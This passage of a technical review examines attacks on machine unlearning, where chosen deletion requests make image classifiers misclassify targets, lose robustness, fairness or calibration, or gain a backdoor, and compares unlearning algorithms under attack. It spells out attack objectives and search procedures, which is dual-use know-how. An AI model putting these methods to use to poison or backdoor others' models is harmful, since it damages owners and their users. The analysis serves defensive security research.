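Hu and colleagues show how badly this can mislead a ranking even in linear regression. Each record has a leverage h, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly its own label determines the model's prediction for it. Retraining without the record has 1/(1 − h) times the effect that the ranking predicts, so at a leverage of 0.8 the ranking underestimates the effect fivefold. Correcting every score for leverage doesn't solve the problem. If the data contain c identical copies of a record, deleting all of them has

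c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of deleting one. For two copies with a leverage of 0.4 each, the ratio is 6. While one copy remains, it holds the fitted line roughly where it was, and each copy looks unimportant when scored alone. The opposite happens too: two records with the highest individual effects can achieve less together than one of them would alone.

A natural improvement is to delete the top record, refit the model, score the remaining records again, and repeat. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, this did better than a fixed ranking, including on classification tasks and neural networks, but it requires rescoring the records after every deletion. It also can't undo an early deletion. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five points on a graph, where the analyst must remove three to change the slope of the fitted line as much as possible. The most influential single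 point isn't among the best three, so a procedure that removes it first never finds them.

For a line with one slope, Konrad and Kuschnig can find the best set exactly. Removing a set S changes the slope by

(Σ x_i r_i over the removed points) / (Σ x_i² over the remaining points),

where r_i is the point's distance above or below the fitted line, and x_i is its horizontal position after adjustment for any other variables. The top of the fraction is the pull that the removed points exerted. The bottom is the curvature left behind, and it shrinks when the removed points lie far out, which magnifies the effect of everything else. The method starts with a guess η for the largest possible change, ranks points by x_i r_i + η x_i², takes the top k, replaces η with the change they produce, and repeats until the set stays the same. They prove that the final set is the best one. No comparable method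 exists for a neural network, so an attack on one may overlook the most harmful request, and its failure is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### What makes an attack easier

*Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks* tested its selection attack mainly on CIFAR-10 and on Diabetes, a dataset of 70,692 health-survey responses, with ten trials per experiment. An attack succeeded if the model put the test input in the attacker's chosen class or, in the easier untargeted version, in any wrong class. Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 67% to 82% of the time across five unlearning algorithms, compared with 4% to 13% for random deletions.

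In one of several further experiments on which conditions help the attacker, all the deletions came from the class under attack, which left that class under-represented. These deletions made up 1% to 5% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 5% to 25% on Diabetes. The attack's success rose with the number of deletions, while removing a small share of the class at random had little effect. The upper end of the CIFAR-10 range is a very large request, because 5% of the training data is 2,500 images, or half of one class.

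Another experiment tested whether deletions that made the model misclassify one test input would also make it misclassify similar inputs. The experimenters grouped each successfully attacked input with those most similar to it, judging similarity by the network's last internal layer. For groups of 50, the targeted success rate was 100% on Diabetes with UnrollSGD and 85% on CIFAR-10 with amnesiac unlearning. Because the attack had already worked on one input in each group, these rates don't measure how often an attacker without a successful request could get a whole group misclassified. The same deletions also caused considerable errors in randomly chosen groups, though fewer than in similar ones. Such widespread errors harm the owner's users, but they also make the attack easier to spot because they would probably show up in a routine accuracy check.

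Redundancy in the training data protects the model. The experimenters sorted the training images of each class into clusters, kept either 10% or 50% of the points in each cluster, and then deleted between two and ten points from every cluster, the same number from each. Attacks succeeded more often when only 10% of the points had been kept. When a cluster holds many near-duplicates, the model can still learn from the remaining ones what it would have learned from those the attacker removes, as with the identical copies in linear regression.

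A black-box attacker can plan the deletion request on a substitute model. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, requests planned on one network architecture worked on a different one between 68% and 100% of the time. The rate was lowest when the request was planned on VGG-16, an older image classifier, and used against MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones. The attack can also work when the attacker guesses the wrong unlearning algorithm. On the Diabetes dataset, requests planned for one of three algorithms (first-order, second-order and UnrollSGD) succeeded against another at least 88% of the time, even in targeted attacks. The proposed explanation is that models trained on similar data draw similar boundaries between classes, so those boundaries depend on the same records.

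### Tampering with other people's requests

The sequential attack in the same paper requires different powers and isn't a selection attack. The attacker owns no training data, but sees other people's requests to add, modify or delete records one at a time and decides whether to alter each one before the owner acts on it. The attacker can make an imperceptible change to a record being added, or turn a deletion into a modification so that a changed version of the record stays in the training set.

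The attacker tries to steer the model toward a target model that the static attack produced earlier. Each decision affects later ones, and the attacker can't go back to a request that has passed, so they train a small network to decide when and how to intervene. Over 300 requests with first-order unlearning, the interventions steadily reduced the distance between the model's parameters and the target's, while adding random noise to the requests didn't. The attacker would need access to the owner's request system, which a contributor who submits honest requests for their own data doesn't have. Ordinary security for that system would be a direct defence.

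### Weakening resistance to small perturbations

Deletion can also make a model more vulnerable to a separate attack that uses adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the model misclassify it. The usual protection is adversarial training, in which the owner generates such examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, found that even randomly deleting 2% to 10% of the training data made adversarially trained models noticeably less robust. They then looked for the deletions that would reduce robustness the most.

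Their attack, AdvUA, works on the model's internal representation of the data. It chooses deletions that leave few training examples near the target input. It also favours deleting neighbours that lie in the direction the adversarial change pushes the input, because they impede that change. The indicators are the same as before.

The main experiment used only targets that the adversarially trained model classified correctly despite a perturbation of up to 8 steps per pixel on the 0-to-255 scale. After 100 deletions per target with first-order unlearning, perturbations of the same size succeeded about 88% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 90% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Random deletion did poorly. Deleting the training images closest to the target in pixel values did only slightly better, so that kind of closeness doesn't explain the result. AdvUA also worked against SISA,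 succeeding about 66% of the time on CIFAR-10 after 50 deletions per target.

These numbers depend on assumptions that favour the attacker. The main experiments let the attacker request the deletion of any training record, but the useful records are the target's neighbours, which in practice would belong to many different people. Attacking more targets also requires more deletions. At 100 each, 20 images could take 2,000 deletions unless the images shared neighbours.

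Fewer deletions were enough when the model had no adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues built adversarial examples for ImageNet photographs on one network and tried them on another, DenseNet-121. The examples succeeded 61% of the time without unlearning, 88% after 10 deletions and 96% after 30. Deletions also helped an attacker copy a model by querying it. They raised the copy's accuracy from 45% to 86% when the attacker made 100 queries, but only from 86% to 92% with 400 queries. That test used the Iris data, a textbook set of flower measurements, so it is weak evidence of how easily anyone could copy a large commercial model.

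### Widening the gap between groups

A model can treat one group of people worse than another while its overall accuracy stays the same. An attacker can cause this without carefully selecting individual records to delete. *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks* reports that randomly deleting records of white defendants, the smaller group in its experiment on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, widened the model's fairness gap.

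Qian and colleagues look for the worst such deletions in models that predict students' results. Their attacker maximises

L_fair − λ · L_train,

both measured on the retain set after unlearning. L_fair grows as the model gives different scores to students from two groups who have the same true outcome. L_train is the ordinary training loss, and subtracting it keeps the model accurate so that the owner notices nothing. The constant λ sets the balance.

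The damage is measured by equalized odds, which compares how often the model predicts success for women and for men, both among students who succeeded and among those who didn't. The unfairness score is the average of the two gaps. On records of 649 secondary-school students, with logistic regression and first-order unlearning, the chosen deletions raised this score to about 3.1 times its original value. Random deletions raised it by less than 10%, whether they came from all students, only the minority group or only the majority. Accuracy after the attack was 90%.

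The comparison with deletions from a single group shows that the choice of individuals mattered as well as the balance between groups. The size of the harm is harder to judge, because the gap was small to begin with and may still be modest after tripling. With only 649 students, a few changed predictions can also move the score considerably. The pattern was the same in a larger dataset of 21,562 Open University students, where the chosen deletions did much more harm than any of the three random baselines.

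The paper also tests a "partial unlearning" attack, in which the requester asks the owner to replace records with slightly changed versions. This attack raised the gap by about 2.0 times its original value on the Open University data, but it is an altered-request attack, so its results don't show what deleting whole, genuine records can do.

### Making confidence misleading

Many systems act on a model's confidence as well as its answer. A clinic might send uncertain diagnoses to a doctor and accept the rest automatically. Without changing any label, an attack could flood the doctor with easy cases or let doubtful ones skip review. Qian and colleagues designed deletions for both purposes in 2025. To make the model underconfident, one term in the attacker's loss shrinks the gap between the probabilities of the predicted class and its nearest rival. A second term makes the result look natural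 by making the target's probabilities resemble those of ordinary inputs in crowded regions of the data, where models already tend to be underconfident.

They measured the effect by the expected calibration error, the average difference between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is 80% confident on a batch of inputs and right about 60% of them, the error on that batch is 0.20. A combined attack, which made some targets overconfident and others underconfident, had these effects with first-order unlearning:

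| Dataset | Before unlearning | Random deletions | Chosen deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.338 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.204 | 0.209 | 0.431 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.139 | 0.191 | 0.353 |

These figures use the model's raw probabilities. Owners can apply standard corrections that make confidence more accurate, and some of them reduced the damage. With isotonic regression, which refits the probabilities to observed accuracy, the attack raised the error only from 0.157 to 0.190 on ImageNet-100, but from 0.096 to 0.206 on CIFAR-10.

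The experiment again favours the attacker, because it draws the attacker's available records from each target's nearest neighbours. The random baseline removes records from the whole training set. Part of the difference between the last two columns may therefore come from which records the attacker holds rather than how it chooses among them.

### "Benign" data that the attacker prepared

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, attack a model's general accuracy with data that they call benign, although the attacker makes it specially for the attack. The attacker uses dataset condensation to produce a few synthetic images whose average features, as measured by many randomly initialised networks, match those of a much larger set of real images. The attacker contributes these images before training and later asks the owner to delete them.

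The images help the model learn, or at least do no harm, and standard poison detectors flagged none of them. The request also lists exactly what the attacker submitted, so it would pass a check against the training records. But the attacker inserted artificial records to damage the model later, so this is a form of delayed poisoning rather than a selection attack.

In the strongest version, the attacker knows the whole training set and contributes ten synthetic images per class. On CIFAR-10 that is 100 images, or 0.2% of the data. The model's test accuracy was 89.52% before unlearning, and fell as follows:

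| Unlearning method | After deleting ordinary images | After deleting condensed images |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 89.30% | 67.36% |
| Second-order | 89.58% | 57.51% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.39% | 69.79% |
| Amnesiac | 86.01% | 10.25% |

The last figure is no better than random guessing among ten classes. An attacker who knew only 2% of the training data still reduced accuracy to 74.84% with the first-order update. An attacker who knew none of the data used plain handwritten digits to attack a model trained on MNIST-M, which places such digits on coloured backgrounds. Deleting the condensed digits with the first-order update left that model 73.54% accurate, compared with 98.43% after deleting ordinary images.

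Ma and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 model without the condensed images, and it reached 89.72% accuracy, so an owner who retrained without them would lose almost none. The collapse came from the approximate updates, which removed far more than the influence of 100 images. The experiment compared condensed images with ordinary ones and didn't search for the most damaging genuine images, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a contributor of genuine images could destroy by choosing which ones to delete.

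## Creating a backdoor by deletion alone

A backdoor is harder to create by deletion alone than the misclassifications described so far. It must work on any image to which the attacker adds the trigger, including images the attacker has never seen, while the model still handles ordinary images correctly. Backdoors normally enter a model through training images that carry the trigger, but in Liu and colleagues' attack without poisoning, no training image carries it. After the deletions, the attacker adds the trigger, a faint pattern, to new images, and the changed model assigns them to the attacker's chosen class.

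### Three goals in one objective

The attacker has to decide which records to delete and what the trigger looks like. As before, ω_j indicates whether the request names record j, and θ_u is the model after unlearning. The trigger δ is a fixed set of small numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, which the attacker adds to an image. Liu and colleagues minimise

α · Σ ℓ(x_k, y_k) + β · Σ ℓ(x_k + δ, y_t) + γ · Σ ω_j,

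where both losses are those of θ_u and no entry of δ may exceed ε in either direction.

The first term is the loss on ordinary images x_k with their true labels y_k, so keeping it low preserves benign accuracy. The second is the loss on the same images with the trigger added and the target class y_t as the label, so it falls as the model becomes more likely to predict y_t when the trigger is present. The third term counts the deletions. The constants α, β and γ weight the three terms.

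The attacker needs a separate set of images x_k for these calculations. Liu and colleagues used a random 20% of each dataset's test images and measured the results on the other 80%. They set α to 0.3 and β to 1, which gives making the trigger work more than three times the weight of ordinary accuracy.

### Why the attacker cannot choose the trigger in advance

An attacker who plants data can use almost any pattern as a trigger, because the model learns from the poisoned images to link that pattern with the target class. The model can't learn such a link through deletion if the pattern was never in the data. Deletion only shifts the parameters in directions determined by genuine images, so the attacker has to find a pattern that the resulting model happens to respond to.

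A toy model with two inputs shows the difference. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it assigns an input to the target class when the score is above zero. Suppose the weights are (2, −1), a deletion changes them to (3, −2), and the trigger may change each input by at most 0.4. The input (−1.5, −1.5) then gets these scores:

| Trigger | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | −1.5 |
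| (0.4, 0.4), chosen in advance | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| (0.4, −0.4), found by searching | −0.3 | +0.5 |

Without a trigger, the score doesn't change, so testing this input would reveal nothing. The pattern chosen in advance fails on both models. The other pattern is the strongest within the limit because it matches the signs of the weights, but it succeeds only after the deletion makes the model more sensitive to it.

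For a CIFAR-10 image the trigger has 3,072 entries, and a neural network has no such simple rule for the best pattern, so the attacker has to search for it numerically. Because the best pattern depends on the unlearned model, the attacker has to repeat the search whenever the planned deletions change.

### The alternating search

Liu and colleagues alternate between improving the trigger and improving the deletions, starting with the trigger and holding the other fixed each time, until the process converges.

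Fixing the deletions also fixes the unlearned model. The attacker then calculates how the second term changes with each entry of δ and adjusts the entries to lower that term, keeping them all within ε.

With the trigger fixed, the attacker adjusts the indicators, which again take values between 0 and 1. Under first-order unlearning, each indicator's effect on the first two terms of the objective depends on the same inner product of gradients that the earlier shortcut uses to rank records. But the attacker now recalculates the gradient of those two terms at the current unlearned model in every round, which accounts for some of the curvature that a single ranking ignores.

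Liu and colleagues smooth the count of deletions with a very steep sigmoid, equivalent to φ = 100 in the earlier notation. The penalty for extra deletions therefore affects almost only records whose indicators are near the 0.5 cut-off.

The published formula smooths the count, but its unlearning update still includes only the records with indicators above 0.5. If this were implemented literally, a small change in an indicator would almost never change the model, so the search would get no information about which records help the attack. A working version presumably weights each record's gradient by its indicator. Arazzi and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues released no official code, which makes this hard to check.

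### Results when the attacker knows the parameters

The main experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on 100 randomly selected classes of TinyImageNet, a collection of slightly larger photographs. The attacker's images were a random sample of the training set with equal numbers from every class. The target was always the third class, which is birds in CIFAR-10. The trigger could change each colour value by up to 6 steps on CIFAR-10 and 10 on TinyImageNet, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

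The success rate again counts only triggered test images from classes other than the target. Before any deletion, benign accuracy was 91.0% on CIFAR-10 and 62.4% on TinyImageNet. With first-order unlearning, the averages over five runs were:

| Dataset | Attacker's share of training data | Share of training data deleted | Success rate | Benign accuracy after attack | Benign accuracy after random deletions |
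|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 2.1% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 3.5% | 84.8% | 83.5% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 4.1% | 92.3% | 78.9% | 85.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 10% | 2.8% | 54.5% | 60.4% | 61.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 30% | 6.4% | 70.9% | 56.4% | 61.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 50% | 7.7% | 79.3% | 52.5% | 59.6% |

In the first row, the attacker holds 5,000 images and has about 1,050 of them deleted. The model then classifies nearly three quarters of the triggered images from other classes as the target class. Deleting the same number of images at random and adding a random trigger never raised the success rate above 2.0% on CIFAR-10 or 0.4% on TinyImageNet.

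Success rises with the attacker's share of the training data, but so does the number of deletions. An attacker with half of CIFAR-10 deletes about 2,050 images, nearly twice as many as an attacker with a tenth. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the increase in success comes from having more images to choose from and how much comes from deleting more of them.

The size of the request matters because a first-order update sums the gradients of the deleted records. With ResNet-18 the unlearning rate was 0.001, so 1,050 deletions moved the parameters by 1.05 times the average gradient of the deleted images. Training used a learning rate of 0.01, so an ordinary step began with 0.01 times the average gradient of its batch. The owner in effect takes one step about a hundred times larger than usual, in a direction the attacker chose. A step that large can easily damage other things the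 model has learned.

The attack also achieved high success rates against second-order unlearning and UnrollSGD, but Liu and colleagues report no test of it against SISA or full retraining. Their attack on SISA used poisoned data. Their results without poisoning therefore cover only approximate unlearning.

### Stealth and the attacker's share

Liu and colleagues describe the attack as stealthy. This is true of the training data, which contains no poisoned images to find, but less convincing for the model's accuracy. They consider a loss of less than 10% acceptable in practice, and most of their results meet that standard. In the strongest CIFAR-10 attack, however, accuracy fell by 12.1 percentage points, and the model misclassified 21 in 100 ordinary images, up from 9.

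An owner who checks accuracy after each round of deletions would notice even the 3.9-point fall in the mildest CIFAR-10 case, because the sampling error for a 91% accurate model tested on 10,000 images is only about 0.3 points. However, the check wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

Honest deletions can also lower accuracy, which gives the attacker better cover. In the 50% case on CIFAR-10, deleting the same number of random images lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, almost half of the loss in the attack. The loss can be larger with other settings. Zhao and colleagues, who study backdoors planted in correctly labelled images, deleted 250 random images from a clean CIFAR-10 model with an unlearning rate of 0.025. Accuracy fell from 93.68% to 86.29%. An owner used to such losses might not find another one suspicious, but might also stop using a method that does so much damage.

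The claim that the attacker needs to delete only a small subset also depends on the comparison. In the first case, the request covers 2.1% of the training set but 21% of the attacker's own images. Every attacker in the experiments holds at least a tenth of all the data. Someone with 1% of CIFAR-10 would have only 500 images, fewer than half the number deleted in the first case, so these results can't simply be extended to ordinary contributors. At the same percentages, an attacker targeting a dataset of 10 million photographs would have to contribute a million and have about 210,000 of them deleted.

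The attacker's sample also covered every class evenly, whereas a real contributor's photographs would probably be concentrated on a few subjects and might not include the images whose deletion would help the attack most.

### Trigger size, step size and other people's deletions

Liu and colleagues varied several conditions for an attacker holding 40% of CIFAR-10, again using ResNet-18 and first-order unlearning. Raising the unlearning rate, which the model's owner chooses, from 0.0005 to 0.0015 made the attack more successful and the model less accurate on ordinary images. Increasing γ, the penalty on deletions, made the attack less successful.

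Raising the trigger's limit from 4 to 8 steps per colour value improved both attack success and benign accuracy, probably because a stronger trigger relies less on the deletions, so the attacker can leave more of the model intact. However, people or filters may notice the stronger trigger more easily.

This result leaves open how much the trigger could do without any deletions. Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, showed on CIFAR-10 that a single faint pattern can mislead a network that nobody has tampered with. They searched for one pattern that would push images of every kind toward a chosen class. When the pattern's size was 5% of the average image's, the network assigned more than 80% of images to that class. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. A trigger that changes every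 colour value by the full 6 steps would measure about 4.5% on the same scale.

The comparison is rough because Hirano and Takemoto used different networks and limited the pattern's total size, so individual pixels could change by more than 6 steps. Still, an optimised trigger might have achieved some of the 72.3% success rate before the attacker deleted anything. Liu and colleagues report no success rate for an optimised trigger on the original model, and their random baseline doesn't provide one because its trigger is also random. The effect of the unlearning rate suggests that the deletions contribute to the attack's success, but it doesn't show how much.

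Zhao and colleagues, whose attack does plant data, guard against this problem by training the trigger so that a clean model still classifies triggered images correctly. The trigger succeeded only 3.93% of the time on a clean model, and 7.29% after 250 random deletions. A similar check on the attack without poisoning would show how much of its backdoor comes from the choice of deletions.

Other people's deletion requests weaken the attack but don't stop it. Liu and colleagues mixed the attacker's deletions with others chosen at random from the rest of the training set and had the owner unlearn them all together. When the random deletions made up 60% of the total, the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time.

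First-order unlearning helps to explain this, because the honest records add their gradients to the update without removing the attacker's. They would cancel the attack only if their combined gradient happened to point against it, and there is no particular reason to expect that of randomly chosen records. A model owner therefore can't rely on many honest requests to hide or dilute the effect of a malicious one.

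### When the attacker can only query the model

In the black-box version, the attacker trains a substitute model to match both the class probabilities from the owner's model and the true labels. Matching the probabilities is weighted three times as heavily as matching the labels. A service that returned only its top answer would give the attacker less information for training the substitute.

Both the deletions and the trigger then have to transfer from the substitute to the owner's model. The selected images must move the owner's parameters in a useful direction, and the resulting model must respond to a pattern designed for a different one. With 40% of CIFAR-10 and first-order unlearning, the success rates were:

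| Attacker's substitute | Owner uses ResNet-18 | Owner uses VGG-16 | Owner uses MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57.0% | 57.1% | 44.9% |
| VGG-16 | 34.9% | 64.8% | 50.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.3% | 60.5% | 64.0% |

The attack worked best in every column when the attacker's architecture matched the owner's. Even then, it succeeded 57.0% of the time against ResNet-18, compared with about 88% for an attacker who had the same share of the data and knew the parameters. The weakest attack, planned on MobileNetV2 against ResNet-18, succeeded only 22.3% of the time. Planning on ResNet-18 against MobileNetV2 succeeded 44.9% of the time, so two networks may not be equally useful as substitutes for each other.

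These attacks were also easier to notice. Before unlearning, the three owner models were 91.0%, 89.3% and 87.6% accurate. Unlearning lowered their accuracy by 5.9 to 17.2 points. In the 22.3% case it fell by 11.9 points, even though the model still did not assign most triggered images to the target class. Liu and colleagues do not report how many deletions the black-box attacks used.

After the deletion, an attacker could try to improve the trigger by querying the changed model and training a new substitute. Liu and colleagues don't describe this step. It might recover some of the lost success, since the attacker has to settle on the deletions before submitting the request but can still change the trigger afterward.

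The second attack plants a trigger before training. With 10% of CIFAR-10 and poison in 1% of the training images, it succeeded 58.4% of the time when the attacker knew the parameters, compared with 72.3% without poisoning. But when the attacker used MobileNetV2 as a substitute for ResNet-18, it succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 22.3% without poisoning. A planted trigger probably transfers better because the owner's model has trained on it. A trigger optimised on a substitute depends on the two models sharing weaknesses.

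### Follow-ups and attempted comparisons

Later researchers mostly returned to planted data. In *BadFU* (2025), the attacker takes part in federated learning, where participants train on their own data and send model updates to a central server. The attacker adds camouflage samples to their own data and later has them deleted. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) explores how an attacker can use unlearning to remove a backdoor after exploiting it. Neither paper tests whether deleting genuine data can create a backdoor.

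*Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication. It compares its own method with an attack labeled "AwoP", the abbreviation Liu and colleagues use for the attack without poisoning. On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, first-order unlearning of 5% of the data raised AwoP's success rate from 22.60% to 86.00%, while test accuracy fell only from 48.05% to 47.00%.

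However, Zhou and colleagues describe this attack as injecting a trigger into the frequency domain, which means altering an image's fine or coarse patterns instead of individual pixels. Liu and colleagues plant the trigger this way in their second attack. The rerun therefore seems to have used poisoned data, even though it was labeled as the clean attack. It supports the claim that deletion can strengthen an existing backdoor, but it doesn't confirm that deletion alone can create one.

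The comparison by Arazzi and colleagues has a similar problem. They had no code to run, so they compared their own attack, which also poisons the training data, with the results published in the earlier paper. For VGG, they list a success rate of 64.8% for the earlier attack with poisoning. In the earlier paper, that is the rate for the black-box attack without poisoning, and the corresponding rate with poisoning is 77.3%. They also say the comparison uses 5% poisoning, but the 45.0% they cite for ResNet came from an experiment with 0.5%.

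Later papers have blurred the distinction between the two attacks. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, describe Liu and colleagues' work only as poisoned training data that a later unlearning request activates. Zhao and colleagues group it with attacks that generally rely on wrong or manipulated labels, though the first attack alters no data and the second keeps every label correct.

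Qian and colleagues continued research on attacks with genuine deletions in a 2025 study of misleading confidence, which shares an author with the backdoor paper but did not create a trigger. The direct evidence for a backdoor made only by deletion still comes from Liu and colleagues' own experiments on two image datasets, with one target class in each.

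## How gradient-based, second-order and sharded unlearning compare under attack

Two studies have tested selection attacks on several unlearning algorithms, using genuine deletions, and they disagree about which algorithm is safest. Much of the difference they found between algorithms seems to come from the settings the experimenters chose for each one, especially how far each update moves the model.

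### Two head-to-head comparisons

*Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* compared five algorithms using its targeted attack, which makes the model put one test input in a particular wrong class. The success rates for chosen and random deletions were:

| Algorithm | Diabetes, chosen | Diabetes, random | CIFAR-10, chosen | CIFAR-10, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
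| First-order | 100 ± 0% | 4 ± 3% | 80 ± 4% | 8 ± 4% |
| Second-order | 100 ± 0% | 6 ± 4% | 82 ± 4% | 10 ± 8% |
| UnrollSGD | 100 ± 0% | 4 ± 3% | 78 ± 6% | 6 ± 3% |
| Amnesiac | 98 ± 2% | 8 ± 4% | 74 ± 8% | 4 ± 3% |
| SISA | 74 ± 7% | 47 ± 12% | 67 ± 8% | 13 ± 5% |

On CIFAR-10, the second-order method came out two points more vulnerable than the first-order one, but this difference means little because each figure has a margin of four points. Even the widest gap, 15 points between second-order and SISA, is uncertain. If the margins in the table are standard errors, as the paper says the shaded bands in its graphs are, that gap is only about 1.7 times its own standard error.

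On Diabetes, the attack nearly always worked against the first four algorithms, so the results don't show which of them is most resistant. It worked 74% of the time against SISA, but random deletions worked 47% of the time, so the attacker's choice of deletions added only 27 percentage points.

Attacks on SISA may also be harder to plan, because no simple formula predicts the result of retraining the affected models. Its lower attack success rates could therefore reflect worse plans rather than a safer method.

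Liu and colleagues compared three approximate algorithms using their backdoor attack without poisoning. The table gives the success rate on ResNet-18, with the share of the training set that the attacker had deleted in brackets:

| Dataset | Attacker's share | First-order | Second-order | UnrollSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 72.3% (2.1%) | 64.7% (2.7%) | 58.1% (2.2%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 84.8% (3.5%) | 78.8% (3.7%) | 80.7% (2.3%) |
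| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 92.3% (4.1%) | 80.9% (4.3%) | 85.8% (3.1%) |
| TinyImageNet | 10% | 54.5% (2.8%) | 50.7% (2.7%) | 73.3% (3.2%) |
| TinyImageNet | 30% | 70.9% (6.4%) | 65.3% (6.8%) | 86.3% (4.4%) |
| TinyImageNet | 50% | 79.3% (7.7%) | 70.2% (8.0%) | 90.1% (5.2%) |

Here the second-order method looks safer than the first-order one in every row, by about 4 to 11 points. UnrollSGD's rank varies. It was the least vulnerable of the three on CIFAR-10 when the attacker held 10% of the data, but the most vulnerable on TinyImageNet whatever share the attacker held.

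The number of deletions also varies between columns, because the attacker's search balances extra deletions against extra success separately for each algorithm. With 30% of CIFAR-10, the attacker deleted about 1,750 images under first-order unlearning and 1,150 under UnrollSGD, for success rates only four points apart. If the owner had capped requests at 1,150 images, UnrollSGD might have looked like the worse choice.

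### Are second-order updates more moderate?

Liu and colleagues suggest that the second-order method may do better because it estimates a record's influence more accurately and so makes more moderate updates. If that is right, the method should also do less harm when the deletions are random. The next table gives benign accuracy after the attacker's deletions, then after the same number of random ones. Before any deletion, benign accuracy was 91.0% on CIFAR-10 and 62.4% on TinyImageNet.

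| Dataset | Attacker's share | First-order | Second-order | UnrollSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 87.1% / 89.3% | 88.8% / 89.6% | 89.1% / 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 83.5% / 86.6% | 86.6% / 89.0% | 84.3% / 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 78.9% / 85.2% | 84.6% / 87.7% | 80.6% / 89.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 10% | 60.4% / 61.9% | 60.8% / 61.2% | 57.3% / 62.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 30% | 56.4% / 61.4% | 57.5% / 59.2% | 53.5% / 62.4% |
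| TinyImageNet | 50% | 52.5% / 59.6% | 55.8% / 58.0% | 52.3% / 61.1% |

The explanation that second-order updates are more moderate fits CIFAR-10 but not TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, the second-order model lost 1.2, 3.2 and 4.4 points to random deletions as the attacker's share rose, while the first-order model lost 0.5, 1.0 and 2.8 points with nearly the same numbers of deletions. The second-order update thus did more damage when there was no attack, yet the attack still succeeded less often against it.

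Whether a second-order update is moderate also depends on the first-order step size it is compared with. The second-order update divides the summed gradient by the curvature in each direction, while the first-order update multiplies it by the unlearning rate τ, which was 0.001 for ResNet-18. The two updates are equal in directions where the curvature of the total loss is 1,000, or 0.02 per record with 50,000 records. The second-order step is shorter where the curvature is higher and longer where it is lower.

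With a smaller τ, the first-order method would have changed the model less than the second-order method in more directions. In Liu and colleagues' test, lowering τ reduced the attack's success and preserved more accuracy. The second-order method also had lower attack success and higher accuracy than the first-order one in every row of the tables. A model owner might therefore get similar protection by lowering τ, although a smaller step also removes less of what the model learned from the deleted records.

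Another doubt concerns the Hessian, which Liu and colleagues calculated from the attacker's own data because an attacker wouldn't have the rest of the training set. When the attacker held 10% of the data, they estimated the curvature of a network with about 11 million parameters from 5,000 images. If only the attacker's plan relied on this estimate, its errors would have led to less damaging deletions and made the unlearning method look safer than it is. If the simulated owner used it too, the experiment tested a cruder update than a real owner would apply.

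As the attacker's share grew, the gap between the first two methods went from 7.6 points to 6.0 and then 11.4 on CIFAR-10, and from 3.8 to 5.6 to 9.1 on TinyImageNet. If poor planning were the main cause, the gap should have shrunk, because a larger share should improve the estimate. The Hessian's scale may matter more than its accuracy. A Hessian summed over a tenth of the data is roughly a tenth as large, which makes the update about ten times as long unless someone rescales it, and Liu and colleagues don't mention doing so.

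### UnrollSGD and the length of training

UnrollSGD's change in rank between CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet probably has a similar cause. Liu and colleagues applied it to models that they had fine-tuned for one pass through the data on CIFAR-10 and five on TinyImageNet. UnrollSGD's step is proportional to the number of passes, so if the learning rate and batch size are the same, each deletion moves the TinyImageNet model by five times as large a multiple of the record's gradient. The change in rank may reflect this difference in step size as much as any difference between the images.

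A model owner who tested UnrollSGD only with random deletions would not have seen how vulnerable it was to attack. Random deletions reduced its accuracy by at most 1.3 points on either dataset, in most cases less than they did for either of the other two methods. On TinyImageNet, however, the attacker's deletions reduced its accuracy by about 5 to 10 points and produced more effective backdoors than they did with either of the other methods.

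### What the SISA backdoor test covers

In Liu and colleagues' only test of SISA, the attacker had planted a trigger in 3% of the training images. The attacker also knew the shard models and which of the five shards held the planted images. To choose which images to delete, the attacker fine-tuned each affected shard's model on them and observed how each image influenced the attack. This worked better than random deletion whether the attacker targeted two, three or four shards. But because the training data was poisoned, the test doesn't show whether deleting genuine images alone can create a backdoor under SISA. In these two studies, the only SISA figures from unpoisoned data are the misclassification rates in the first table.

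### Planning for the wrong algorithm

Both studies also had the attacker plan for one algorithm while the owner used another. *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks* did this with targeted misclassification on Diabetes, and Liu and colleagues with the backdoor on CIFAR-10, where the attacker held 40% of the data. Each row below shows one plan, and each column the algorithm the owner actually used:

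| Attacker plans for | Diabetes, first-order | Diabetes, second-order | Diabetes, UnrollSGD | CIFAR-10, first-order | CIFAR-10, second-order | CIFAR-10, UnrollSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 100% | 88% | 96% | 88% | 76% | 68% |
| Second-order | 100% | 100% | 94% | 78% | 81% | 75% |
| UnrollSGD | 100% | 94% | 100% | 72% | 74% | 85% |

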